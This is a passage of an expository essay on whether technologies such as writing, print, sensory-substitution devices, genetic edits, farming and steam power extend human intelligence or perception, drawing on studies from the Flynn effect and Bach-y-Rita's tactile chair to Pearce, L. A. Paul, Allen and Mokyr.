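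The figure of 1.2 may be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* notes that an early IQ test measures ability imperfectly, so adjusting for its result doesn't remove all of the earlier difference. Suppose future university students are really ten points ahead at the start, and a fifth of the variation in scores within each group is measurement error. Adjusting for the test then removes only eight of the ten points. The other two look like an effect of university, of about 0.7 points a year over a three-year degree.

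Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not say whether school raises general ability or separate skills, because most of the studies they analysed reported individual tests. Psychologists usually estimate general ability from how far people who do well on one mental test also do well on others. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* used this approach on about a thousand Scots who took tests at 11 and again at around 70. The results best fitted the idea that education improves particular skills directly, without raising general ability. This agrees with the pattern among the Vai, though it is one study of one generation.

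These studies also say little about literacy itself. The laws mostly affected teenagers, who could already read, so they measure what further schooling adds.

### A century of rising scores

Average IQ scores rose in many countries for most of the twentieth century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. He compared groups of Americans who had taken both an old IQ test and a newer one. They scored higher on the old test, which meant the earlier generation's average was easier to beat. Between 1932 and 1978, average scores rose by almost 14 points, or about three points a decade.

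Such a rapid change cannot be mainly genetic, so something in people's surroundings must raise test scores a great deal. Literacy does not explain the rise well in the United States, where the census counted fewer than one person in twenty as illiterate by 1930. Longer schooling could explain part of it. If a country added five years of schooling over a century and each year raised scores by two points, schooling would account for ten of the roughly thirty points gained. This assumes that the gains from successive years add up, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested that assumption. Nutrition and health also improved over the same decades, and families became smaller, all of which are plausible causes.

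The gains were very uneven. Among American children between 1947 and 2002, Flynn found a rise of about 24 points on a test that asks how two things are alike, but only about two points each on arithmetic and general knowledge. The pattern reminded him of Luria's villagers. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1900 might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas a modern child says that both are mammals. Flynn said people had put on "scientific spectacles", by which he meant a habit of classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases.

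If general ability had risen, scores should have improved most on the tests that reflect it best. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues checked this in five data sets and found that a rise in the common factors behind the tests could not account for the gains. Part of the change was in the tests, because the same score no longer meant quite the same thing for different generations. In Norway, scores have also fallen among men born after about 1975. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same fall between older and younger brothers, so a change in which families have children cannot explain it.

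The Flynn effect is therefore weaker evidence for the intelligence view than its size suggests. Classifying and reasoning hypothetically probably did become more common, and both are useful well beyond IQ tests. But when scores rise 24 points in one skill and two in another, it is hard to say that people became more intelligent in general.

### Two sets of tables on one desk

Print might have mattered even if it didn't make individual readers more intelligent. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print transformed astronomy before the telescope by letting one person consult many records at once. Copernicus made relatively few observations. But during his lifetime, printed editions made Ptolemy's astronomy and the medieval tables based on it much easier to obtain, so he could study their inconsistencies at home instead of traveling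 from library to library.

In 1563, at sixteen, Tycho Brahe watched Jupiter pass Saturn and checked the date in two sets of printed tables. The older set was wrong by about a month, and the newer one, based on Copernicus, by several days. Neither was accurate enough for him, and he spent much of his life making better measurements. Comparing the texts showed what needed observing, much as Leibniz later hoped his universal language would.

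Eisenstein also stressed that print preserves texts and makes them uniform. If a scribe miscopies one digit in a thousand, a table of 10,000 digits gains about ten errors each time it is copied, and about a hundred after ten successive copyings. Printers also made mistakes, but the copies in an edition mostly shared them, so one list of corrections could serve every reader.

Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early print was not inherently reliable. Printers pirated books, altered them and corrected pages partway through a run, so copies of one edition could differ. Readers trusted printed books only after printers, booksellers and learned societies had worked out ways of vouching for them. One of Johns's examples is the astronomer John Flamsteed, whose observations Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published in 1712 in a form he had not approved. Flamsteed later obtained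 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their contents. His own version appeared only after his death.

Johns is persuasive about uniformity, so some of the credit Eisenstein gave to the press belongs to institutions. His objection does less to weaken her point about comparison. Tycho didn't need perfect copies, because a few misprints would not have made a whole set of tables wrong by a month. Kepler's work limits her argument in a different way. Print had helped to create the problem he solved, but he needed access to Tycho's manuscript notebooks to find the orbit of Mars.

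### With and without the page

Holding information fixed, as in the earlier test, shows that writing has two effects. Ptolemy, working around AD 150, used eclipses that Babylonian observers had recorded in 721 and 720 BC. He could not have deduced when they happened from anything he saw himself, so for him the records extended perception into the past. Their age made them valuable, because when someone works out the average length of a month from two eclipses, any error in the time between them is divided among all the months in that interval. An error of an hour shifts the answer by about seven seconds over 40 years, but by only a third of a second over 850 years.

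Writing also helped Ptolemy calculate with the records once he had them. He had to convert Babylonian dates into his own calendar, correct for the Moon's uneven speed and carry long calculations through many steps. Writing out the steps gave him no new information about the Moon, but few people could have done the work in their heads. A Vai funeral list serves both purposes on a smaller scale. A family can use it to look up what a guest gave ten years ago, which they may have forgotten, and to add up what they owe.

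The psychological tests mostly left out this second kind of help. Luria's villagers answered aloud, the Vai explained a board game from memory, and people taking an IQ test may not consult a library. Such tests fairly check Ong's claim that writing changes how people think even when they are speaking. But they can't show how much better people reason with a page in front of them, which also counts as an extension of intelligence under the definition used here. That improvement is fairly general, because people can use the same pen and paper for taxes, law and astronomy. Still, most people who can read can't multiply 1,677 by 365 without paper, and the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that this widely useful tool makes the mind itself more capable.

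## Can a technology give people a new sense?

People who learn to read can take in words by eye as well as by ear, but reading is not usually called a new sense. It is less clear whether a belt that always buzzes on the side facing north, or a camera that turns its image into a pattern of touch on a blind person's back, gives its user a new sense. Inventors often say that such devices do, but the claim can mean at least three things.

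Giving people a new sense may mean only giving them new information through an existing one, as when a driver hears from a parking sensor how close the wall is. It may also mean giving them a new perceptual skill, so that they stop decoding the signal and simply notice what it stands for. Or it may mean giving them a kind of experience they have never had before. New information and new experience each count as an extension of perception, but they call for different evidence. Experimenters can test what people know and how quickly they know it, but they mostly have to ask people what an experience is like.

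### Bats and Mary

Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the taste of coffee. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel discussed bats, which find their way by listening to the echoes of their own shrieks. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but that only shows how it would feel for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel doubted that even a complete physiology of bats would reveal how being a bat feels to the bat. He allowed that blind people who detect obstacles by clicking their tongues might come a little closer to knowing.

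In 1982, Frank Jackson imagined a scientist named Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about color and color vision. Then she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something new, and concluded that not all facts are physical.

Mary has all the physical information, and we can assume she reasons perfectly. If she still learns something when she leaves the room, some gains come only from experience, not from better thinking. Daniel Dennett denied that she would learn anything. He argued that if someone handed her a blue banana as a trick, she would notice, because she already knew everything about color. Jackson himself eventually gave up his conclusion. David Lewis thought that Mary gains no new fact, only the ability to recognize, remember and imagine red. His reply is attractive because it explains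 why leaving the room matters without adding non-physical facts to the world. But even on his account, Mary can't get these abilities by studying harder.

### A picture on the back

In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues in San Francisco built 400 vibrators into the back of a dental chair, in a 20-by-20 grid. A blind person sat in the chair and steered a television camera, and each vibrator buzzed when its part of the picture was bright. The group announced the device in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969), both as an aid for the blind and as a way to study how the brain handles sensory signals. In an extract reprinted in Active Archives' *A vision substitution system*, they describe training six blind people, who said the sensations seemed to come from in front of the camera, not from their backs.

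*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) reported on a larger group of 25 people blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and over 50 sighted people, though not everyone did every task. At first, participants found it nearly impossible to tell a circle from a square or a triangle. With the camera fixed and nobody correcting their mistakes, they were still close to guessing after 60 trials. When they could sweep the camera across the shapes and heard at once if they were wrong, they made no errors in the third block of 18 trials and answered within about a second.

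Seven of the people blind from birth trained for more than 40 hours each. They learned to identify about 25 things, including a telephone and a stuffed animal. Identifying a new object could take 15 minutes at first, but by its fifth appearance they could often name it within ten seconds. They could also describe the arrangement of objects on a table when one partly hid another. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly made the image swell. One participant, a psychologist, had taught students for years that things look larger as they come closer, but he grasped it with a shock only when he felt it happen on his back.

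One comparison of touch and sight comes close to giving both groups the same information. Six experienced blind people felt a camera's picture as 400 points on their backs, while six sighted people saw the same points on a screen. The two groups made one mistake in 480 answers about whether stripes were vertical or horizontal. When judging which way a checkerboard tilted, the sighted group was right 97% of the time and took 2.8 seconds, while the blind group was right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds. White and colleagues blamed much of the delay on the wheels the blind participants had to turn to move the camera, and thought the coarse picture was the main limit. But the coarse picture can't explain the gap in accuracy, because both groups had the same points. The skin may lose some of the detail, or people who have never seen may need longer to learn how a tilted surface looks.

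Bach-y-Rita concluded in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness* that "we see with our brain, not our eyes." But he could not make the device work outside the laboratory. He told Discover magazine (Zimmer, 1993) that a few people had learned to recognize faces, but only against an uncluttered background with strong contrast. He said that taking a minute to recognize a face proves something about the brain but is no use on a street. In the late 1970s he left the field for some years.

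### More like reading than seeing

Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, argue that using a device that turns images into touch or sound is more like reading than seeing, and that researchers have been too quick to call it seeing. A child who learns to read already understands speech, and learns a code that connects marks on a page with words she knows. Her understanding of print therefore depends on her understanding of speech. In the same way, they say, trained users connect buzzes or tones with shapes and objects they already know by other means.

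The comparison works best for the vOICe, a device that turns a camera's picture into sound. It scans the scene from left to right, giving higher points a higher pitch and brighter points more volume. Deroy and Auvray call the code largely arbitrary, so people usually need lessons in it. Users identify a new object faster if it belongs to the same category as the objects they trained on, which suggests that they rely on what they know about objects as well as what they hear. Nobody has shown that users of these devices can track several moving things at once, as sighted people can. Deroy and Auvray suspect that better hardware will not remove such limits, because part of the trouble is having to learn a translation.

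They also find the evidence for visual experience thin. The most quoted description, in which the sensations leave the back and become objects in space, comes from one philosophy student. Two people who had gone blind later in life reported seeing images when they used the vOICe, but they may have been remembering the colors of familiar things. In one experiment, researchers magnetically stimulated the visual cortex of blind people who had trained with a device worn on the tongue. Three of the eight who had been blind from early in life, and one of the five who had lost their sight later, felt something on their tongues. If activity in the visual cortex were enough for visual experience, they should have seen something.

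A common reply to the comparison with reading is that users learn more than a list of pairs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they can recognize objects that were not in their training, and they can still use the device after it is moved to another part of the body. This rules out rote memory, but it doesn't count against the comparison, because readers can also read words they have never seen. The people who ducked are a better objection, since nobody ducks at the word "ball". The psychologist had also known the rule about size and distance in words for years before he felt it. Deroy and Auvray can answer that the analogy is weaker for devices that press a shape on the skin, since a square on the back resembles a square on a screen in a way that a chord does not.

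In *Sensory Substitution is Substitution*, Jean-Rémy Martin and François Le Corre argue instead that these devices convey the location and shape of things, which sight, touch and hearing can all reveal, and that the resulting experience is simply spatial. This would explain why sighted people who tried the vOICe blindfolded disagreed about what it was like. Many said it was more like seeing when they located things and more like hearing when they identified them, and some compared it to sonar. Auvray, in *Learning to use sensory substitution devices*, has since described the result as an extension of people's capacities that doesn't reduce to any existing sense. On all these accounts, users gain information and skill, but whether they also gain a new kind of experience is unresolved.

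### A sense of north

Bach-y-Rita's chair gave blind people information that sighted people already had. A device that detects the Earth's magnetic field gives people information that no human sense normally provides, which makes it augmentation in Humphreys's terms. In 2005 Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues at the University of Osnabrück described the feelSpace belt, which has a compass and a ring of vibrators. The vibrator closest to north buzzes. Four people wore the belt for six weeks, and the researchers compared them with four who did not.

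The signal improved the wearers' performance in navigation tests, and their results became erratic when it conflicted with their other senses. Two of the four said that the nature of their experience had changed. One wearer, Udo Wächter, told Wired in 2007 that he had a sort of map of the city in his head and felt that he couldn't get lost. In a later study, people who trained with the belt for seven weeks showed changes in sleep and brain activity, and reported changes in how they perceived space. The belt clearly gave wearers more information, but a change in experience is harder to judge from two people out of four, especially since anyone who carries a compass all day for six weeks will think about direction more than usual.

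In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler (2018) asks when a device stops being a tool and becomes a sense. His example is the North Sense, a tiny device that people attach to the upper chest with piercings. It stays on permanently and vibrates when it faces magnetic north. Its designer, Cyborg Nest, calls it an artificial sense organ. Wheeler agrees that it gives its wearer a new sense if it is part of her sensory machinery in the way her ears are, but he says the hard part is whether it meets that condition.

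Wheeler considers one condition, which he calls transparency. A skilled carpenter attends to the job, not the hammer, and a blind person with a cane notices the curb, not the cane. But a walker with an ordinary compass looks at the needle and then works out which way to go. Wheeler treats transparency as necessary but not sufficient for a device to become part of the mind. He accepts the odd consequence that a device can be part of someone's mind in the morning and stop being part of it when it breaks down at noon.

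Some evidence suggests that the North Sense can become transparent. Liviu Babitz of Cyborg Nest said that after several weeks he sometimes did not feel the vibrations, although the device was working. His colleague Scott Cohen said, a few hours after his was fitted, that he remembered his position in the room vividly and its colors only vaguely. Both men had an interest in the product. People also stop feeling their watches, so not noticing a vibration may only mean that the skin has got used to it. A better test would shift the device's north by 40 degrees without telling the wearer. If he then set off in the wrong direction without having felt anything, the signal would be guiding him without his attention.

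Wheeler worries about transparent devices that also interpret what they detect. He imagines a headset that classifies situations with a neural network and passes the results to its wearer so smoothly that she takes them for her own perceptions. Such networks can make mistakes that no person would make. One that had learned to recognize cars failed to do so after researchers changed the pictures too slightly for people to notice. People misperceive things too, but they have had a lifetime to learn when not to trust their eyes.

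### A third pigment and a new green

Other researchers have changed the eye or controlled the light that reaches it. Male squirrel monkeys can't tell certain colors from gray because they have only two types of cone, the cells that provide color vision. Most people have three. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso, Jay and Maureen Neitz and colleagues reported injecting a virus behind the retinas of two adult males. The virus carried the human gene for a red-sensitive pigment. The monkeys had already learned to touch a patch of colored dots among gray ones to get juice, but they kept failing when the patch was blue-green or red-violet. About 20 weeks after the injection they began to succeed with those colors, and they still could more than two years later.

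Dalton and Sam, two male squirrel monkeys, clearly got new information as adults from a single added gene, but they can't tell us what it looks like. The researchers noted that the new pigment might only have split the monkeys' existing blue-yellow system in two. Any new experience would also be new to them but not to their species, because many female squirrel monkeys are born with three types of cone.

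An advantage of the experiment in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) is that people can describe what they see. Human cones come in three types, L, M and S, which respond most to long, medium and short wavelengths. Any light that stimulates M cones also stimulates some of the others, so the brain never normally receives a signal from M cones alone. The researchers mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each participant's eye, tracked the eye's movements with infrared light, and aimed 100,000 tiny doses of laser light a second at chosen cells. When the researchers targeted only M cones, participants saw a color the researchers named "olo" in a square a little less than twice as wide as the full Moon appears.

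Five people made 222 color matches in all. They could match olo to the nearest single-wavelength light, between 501 and 512 nanometers, only after diluting olo with white. Single-wavelength light is as saturated as natural color gets, so olo lies outside the natural range. Participants rated olo's saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the single-wavelength light. In randomly mixed control trials, the researchers moved every dose of laser light two cones away from its target, and participants saw only the laser's ordinary color. Participants could also tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background, but they did no better than chance in the control trials.

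The controls make the result convincing, even though three of the five participants also co-wrote the paper and, by the researchers' estimate, only a third of the light that the cones absorbed went to the intended cells. Whether olo is a new color depends partly on how one defines a new color. The vision scientist John Barbur told The Guardian that it is just a more saturated green, and the participants called it "teal", "green" and "blue-greenish". Seeing a whole new dimension of color would be much stranger. According to Live Science's *Scientists hijacked the human eye to get it to see a brand-new color*, the researchers think that their method might one day let a color-blind person learn to see a new dimension of color.

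The feelSpace belt gives its wearers information about the world, though there is some doubt about whether it also gives them a new experience. Olo, by contrast, is an experience that no one had had under natural light, but it gives people no information about the world except what a laser is doing to their eyes.

### Pearce's unexplored states

The philosopher David Pearce expects much larger changes. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, predicts that people will use specialized AI to rewrite their own genes, become more intelligent, and then rewrite them again. He contrasts this with the intelligence explosion, in which machines do the improving. The redesigned people would enter forms of consciousness that differ from everything now known as much as sight differs from hearing. In his view, a mind that could not do this would be ignorant of most of what experience can be,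 however fast it solved problems, so the usual accounts of superintelligence leave out something essential. His argument needs five premises:

1. Experiences are physical states, so what they are like is a fact about the world.
2. Far more kinds of experience are possible than anyone has had.
3. A mind can understand a kind of experience only by having it.
4. Digital computers can't have unified experiences.
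5. Some unknown experiences matter, because pleasure and pain matter in themselves.

Pearce assumes only provisionally that experiences are physical states, though many philosophers would accept this. The assumption isn't enough for his argument. If Lewis was right about Mary, a mind that has never had some experience lacks an ability rather than knowledge of a fact, and is more like someone who can't swim than someone who doesn't know chemistry.

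The claim that more kinds of experience are possible has the best support. Psychedelic drugs produce states that people struggle to describe, bats presumably have experiences that people don't, and olo is a small example. Pearce suggests there may be more than millions of unknown kinds, but admits nobody can count them.

Pearce uses Nagel's bat to argue that first-hand experience is necessary. He says that turning sonar into pictures or sounds would not be enough, because a person would need neurons like a bat's. Some philosophers would reply that any system organized in the right way would have the same experiences, whatever it is made of. Pearce thinks that only self-experiment can settle this. But if a surgeon replaced someone's neurons with chips that did exactly the same job, the patient would say that everything felt the same whether or not it did, because the chips would also control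 what the patient said.

Pearce also imagines a tribe of people blind from birth, one of whom takes a drug that gives him visual experiences. He is sure the experiences are important, but the others think he is mad. Pearce's point is that they are wrong to dismiss him. But the man still has no working eyes, so he can't use his visions to find his way or learn what is in front of him. They would become useful only if something connected them to the world, as the red lines on an olo background did in a small way.

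The weakest part of Pearce's argument is his case against digital computers. He conjectures that the unity of experience comes from quantum coherence in the brain, and he says this is not a mainstream view. The physicist Max Tegmark has calculated that such states would last about a tenth of a trillionth of a second in something as warm as a brain. Pearce replies that perception may consist of a very rapid series of them, but he has no direct evidence. He also argued that machines would struggle to understand other minds, because people do it by simulating a world with other people in it. Language models now answer many questions about what people believe or intend, though nobody has shown that the models have experiences. If computers could have experiences, they might explore Pearce's unknown states before any redesigned human did.

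The premise about pleasure and pain creates a problem for the rest of the argument. It is hard to deny that agony matters to whoever is in it. But if pleasure is what makes a new experience valuable, an equally pleasant familiar one is just as valuable, and there is no special reason to seek new ones.

Even if all five premises are true, the engineering may not work. Pearce describes mice that learned faster after scientists gave them extra copies of a gene, but apparently also became more sensitive to pain. He suggests that a person could correct this by altering a second gene, but concedes that the complications soon multiply. Ten changes can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred in 4,950. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, whose reply appears with Pearce's essay, recalls that in the 1980s his colleagues tried to build robots by adding layers of behavior one at a time. Each layer disrupted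 those beneath it, and by the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the project. He thinks that people who edit themselves would spend more and more of their time undoing earlier edits. By contrast, Dalton and Sam needed only one new gene, in cells already connected to the brain.

### Choosing an experience nobody has had

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that it is wonderful, but that no human could understand why. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it and it changes what they care about. She argues that having a first child is often transformative. The formula for the value of information requires a payoff, u, for every outcome. Paul objects that someone choosing whether to become a vampire can't work out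 u in advance.

Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can treat an unknown value like any other unknown. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a new state would be worth 10 to them and a 10% chance that it would be worth −50. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4, so they should accept. If the chances are 80% and 20%, the expected value is −2 and they should refuse. Future parents can estimate the chances by asking people who have children, although Paul doubts that their answers are a good guide. But nobody can say whether 80% or 90% is the better estimate for a state that no one has ever been in.

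Pearce offers a way around this. He thinks that control over the brain's reward system could guarantee that every new state is blissful. That would settle the question for someone who cares only about pleasure, but for everyone else it would make the one source of evidence that might have helped, the testimony of people already in the new state, unreliable. People designed to enjoy the state would recommend it whatever else they had lost, just as Paul's vampires do.

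Paul answers that people can choose such an experience to find out what it is like. That is a good enough reason to spend an afternoon looking at olo, which disappears when the laser is turned off. It is also a fair reason to try the feelSpace belt, although Wächter said he felt lost for a while after he took his off. It is a much weaker reason for a genetic change that also alters what people want, because they may not want to change back.

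## Which great transitions fit neither view?

The agricultural and industrial revolutions set the standard for calling a technology transformative. The technologies most closely tied to them are farming and steam power. Farming got more food from each piece of land, and steam engines did work that had required muscle, wind or falling water. Neither directly extended anyone's senses or mind. If they changed human life mainly by providing more food and power, neither view explains the cases it most needs to explain.

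### Farming

Within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago, people in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes began growing crops, apparently independently. They had no new instrument, and they had probably known for a long time that seeds grow into plants. The Paiute of Owens Valley in California dug ditches to water wild plants but did not sow them. People with brains as large as modern ones had lived for well over 100,000 years without farming, so a sudden gain in intelligence is a poor explanation for so many separate beginnings, and a warmer, steadier climate is a better one.

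Early farmers could improve their crops without planning to. Wild wheat scatters its grain when ripe, but a few mutant plants hold on to theirs. When people cut ripe wheat, mutants made up a larger proportion of the harvest than of the field. People sowed part of each harvest, and over a thousand years or more the mutants came to dominate the crop. Ants, which have very little intelligence, have farmed fungus for tens of millions of years.

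Farming's effects came mostly through population growth. By rough estimates, the world's population grew from 5 million when farming began to 200 million about two thousand years ago. This fortyfold increase averaged less than 0.04% a year, too slow for anyone to notice. In many places, early farmers' skeletons are shorter and less healthy than those of the foragers before them, so the extra food supported more people rather than feeding each person better. Farming did eventually lead to new tools for thought, since Mesopotamian officials developed writing partly to keep track of grain, but this happened some six thousand years after farming began there.

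### General-purpose technologies

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described general-purpose technologies without asking what such technologies extend. They defined these as technologies that are useful in many industries, keep improving, and make it worthwhile for their users to invent things too. A better steam engine makes it profitable to design new mill machinery, and the new mills create demand for better engines. Engine builders and mill owners each ignore the benefit to the other, so both tend to invest too little, and progress can be slow.

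In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), Helpman and Trajtenberg modeled industries that adopt such a technology one after another. Each adoption sets off a two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only after the last one. Steam was at least as slow as this model suggests. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Steam accounted for two-fifths of the growth in output per worker between 1850 and 1870, according to a figure from Crafts quoted in Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009).

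This account doesn't depend on either view, but it is compatible with both, because writing and computers meet the definition just as steam does. It explains how a technology spreads and why that takes so long, but not where the technology came from.

Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, do sort technologies by what they extend. In their scheme farming was a biological transformation, steam a physical one, and AI a cognitive one that resembles language and writing, because it works on symbols and is useful wherever people handle information. They write cognitive output as

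P = A × C^α × K^β × E^γ

where C is cognitive capacity, K is accessible knowledge, E is effort, A is a constant and the exponents add up to one. Writing and print multiply K, while AI multiplies C and E. If each exponent is a third and AI doubles both C and E, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59%. Fang and colleagues call the change a revolution if such a factor passes a threshold, but they don't give the threshold a value, so the formula can't show that AI is one. It also assumes from the start that AI raises cognitive capacity, which is the point in dispute. Their contrast with steam is partly a matter of which question one asks. They note that many people regard AI as a general-purpose technology, a class that includes steam, and AI can resemble language in what it does and steam in how it spreads.

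### From the barometer to the mine pump

The perception view still partly fits the origins of steam power. In the early 1640s Evangelista Torricelli, a follower of Galileo, had a glass tube filled with mercury and turned upside down in a dish. The mercury sank to a height of about 76 centimetres, and he concluded that the weight of the air pressing on the dish held it up. "We live at the bottom of an ocean of elemental air," he wrote in 1644. Four years later Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried one of these barometers up a mountain, and the column fell by about eight centimetres. People can't feel the weight of the air around them, so the barometer gave them information their senses could not.

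In *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?*, Anton Howes sets out the usual story of what followed. Around 1650 Otto von Guericke built a pump that removed air from a closed vessel. When he emptied the space under a piston, the atmosphere pushed the piston down, and by 1672 the force was enough to lift about 1,200 kilograms. Christiaan Huygens and Denis Papin tried to empty the cylinder faster by exploding gunpowder in it, but residue built up after a few strokes. Papin then turned to steam, which takes up far less room once it condenses into water. Matt Ridley's *How Innovation Works* dates Papin's small working model to between 1690 and 1695.

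In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down, which raised a pump rod at the other end of a beam. The cylinder of the 1712 engine, near Dudley in the English Midlands, was about 53 centimetres across. The atmosphere presses with roughly a kilogram on each square centimetre, so a perfect vacuum would have given a push of 2.2 tonnes. The engine got about half of that and delivered about five and a half horsepower, as much as roughly fifty laborers can sustain. By 1718 Henry Beighton had published a table of the cylinder sizes needed to pump a given amount of water from a given depth.

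Howes used to tell this story but now doubts the scientific steps were necessary. In 1615, before the barometer existed, the French engineer Salomon de Caus described a fountain powered by the sun. During the day, heat expanded the air and steam in copper vessels and forced water out. At night the vessels cooled and drew up more water from a cistern. Atmospheric pressure pushed the water up, but de Caus thought it rose because nature avoids a vacuum. In the 1690s Thomas Savery built a pump on much the same principle, with no piston, and people were still installing such pumps in the 1780s. Howes thinks someone could have developed a piston engine from Savery's pump without the work of Torricelli, von Guericke or Papin.

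He argues persuasively that people could use atmospheric pressure without understanding it. But Torricelli's measurement let people calculate how hard the air would push on a piston of a given size, which they couldn't do with the old doctrine about the vacuum. Savery's pump also came eighty years after de Caus's fountain, so Savery could have used the new science if he knew about it. The barometer probably made the steam engine arrive sooner, but how much sooner depends on what Savery and Newcomen had read, and historians know very little about that.

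### Coal, wages and useful knowledge

Allen looks for the cause in prices. He argues that wages in eighteenth-century Britain were remarkably high and energy was remarkably cheap, so British employers had the most to gain from machines that burned coal and saved labor. Suppose an engine replaces twenty men and burns a ton of coal a day. If a man earns one shilling a day and coal costs five shillings a ton, the owner saves fifteen shillings a day, which can go toward the cost of the engine. At half the wage and four times the coal price, the men would cost ten shillings a day and the coal twenty, so the owner would save money by keeping the men.

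Prices can also explain what look like differences in skill. VoxEU's *Why was the Industrial Revolution British?* compares English kilns, which wasted heat, with Chinese ones, which passed the hot air through one chamber after another until it had lost most of its heat. The Chinese design was cleverer, but in England the fuel it saved would not have been worth the cost of building it.

The evidence for cheap coal is stronger than the evidence for high wages. The Roots of Progress explains in its summary of Allen's book that Newcomen's engine used so much fuel that it paid only where fuel was very cheap. Most early engines stood at coal mines. But the historian Judy Stephenson found that some of the famous London wage figures were what contractors charged their clients, not what workers received. Industry also often grew first in English counties with low wages and many skilled mechanics,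 as Nuvolari (2026) notes in *Innovation as economic history*. Cheap coal alone doesn't explain why the engine appeared in 1712, either, because mines near Newcastle had already sold cheap coal for centuries.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, puts knowledge first. He argues that without growing knowledge of nature, people would have run out of improvements to make and the Industrial Revolution would have "fizzled out". His claim differs from the story about Torricelli, since Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, accepts that many early inventions owed little to science directly. Econlib, for example, calls the inventor of the spinning jenny a tinkerer. Mokyr also mentions, in *Long-term economic growth and the history of technology*, that three French scientists correctly described the chemistry of steel in 1786, to no immediate practical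 effect. Engineering also led to science, as when Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics after engineers had argued over high-pressure and low-pressure engines.

He calls this "useful knowledge", and it includes much that nobody would call science. It consists of facts about nature and instructions for doing things. An instruction can work even when people know few of the facts behind it. In the 1740s James Lind showed that citrus fruit cures scurvy, though nobody yet knew about vitamin C. But a technique that people understand so little is hard to improve and easy to spoil. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced lemons with limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and in 1875 scurvy broke out on an Arctic expedition.

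According to Nuvolari, the model figure in Mokyr's account is John Smeaton, not James Watt. Smeaton built small waterwheels, changed one thing at a time and measured how much work each design did, without needing to know why one design worked better. He found that wheels fed from above were about twice as efficient as wheels pushed from below. The result was new, but a patient millwright could have found it centuries earlier. It supports the perception view only if any well-run trial counts as an extension of perception.

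Historians still disagree about how much of this knowledge reached workshops. David Wootton, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, writes that Mokyr's account requires mechanics to have known Robert Boyle's work on air pressure, and that most historians of science credit tinkering instead. Wootton sides with Mokyr. Nuvolari thinks Mokyr and Allen may both be right, because Mokyr explains why people could build the machines and Allen explains why they wanted to. That seems correct for steam, since mine owners had no use for an engine they couldn't afford to run, and cheap coal was no help to anyone who didn't know how to build one. If so, steam power depended on knowledge and prices together, and neither view accounts for prices.

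### More people, better tools

Mokyr defines a society's knowledge as everything that at least one of its members knows. This knowledge can grow without anyone becoming cleverer, if people can find and trust those who know what they need. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth*, he stresses in his recent work how Europeans learned to cooperate outside the family, in guilds, monasteries, cities and universities. Cooperation is thus a third candidate, besides perception and intelligence, for what drives great transitions.

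The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet. People copy one another closely enough to keep an improvement, so the next person can add to it. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children and chimpanzees a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the last. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage in 30 hours. At least two children reached it in five of the eight groups of children. The children taught and imitated one another, and the chimpanzees hardly did.

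In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich worked out how the ratchet depends on numbers. In his model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few, by luck or experiment, do better. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much copies vary. A large group contains more lucky copies. Skill holds steady when N equals e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 620 people if α/β is 7 and about 1,670 if it is 8. Below that number a group slowly loses the skill, although its members are as intelligent as ever.

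Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had much simpler tools than people on the mainland and had stopped making the bone tools of their ancestors. Critics reply that people may give up a tool because they no longer need it.

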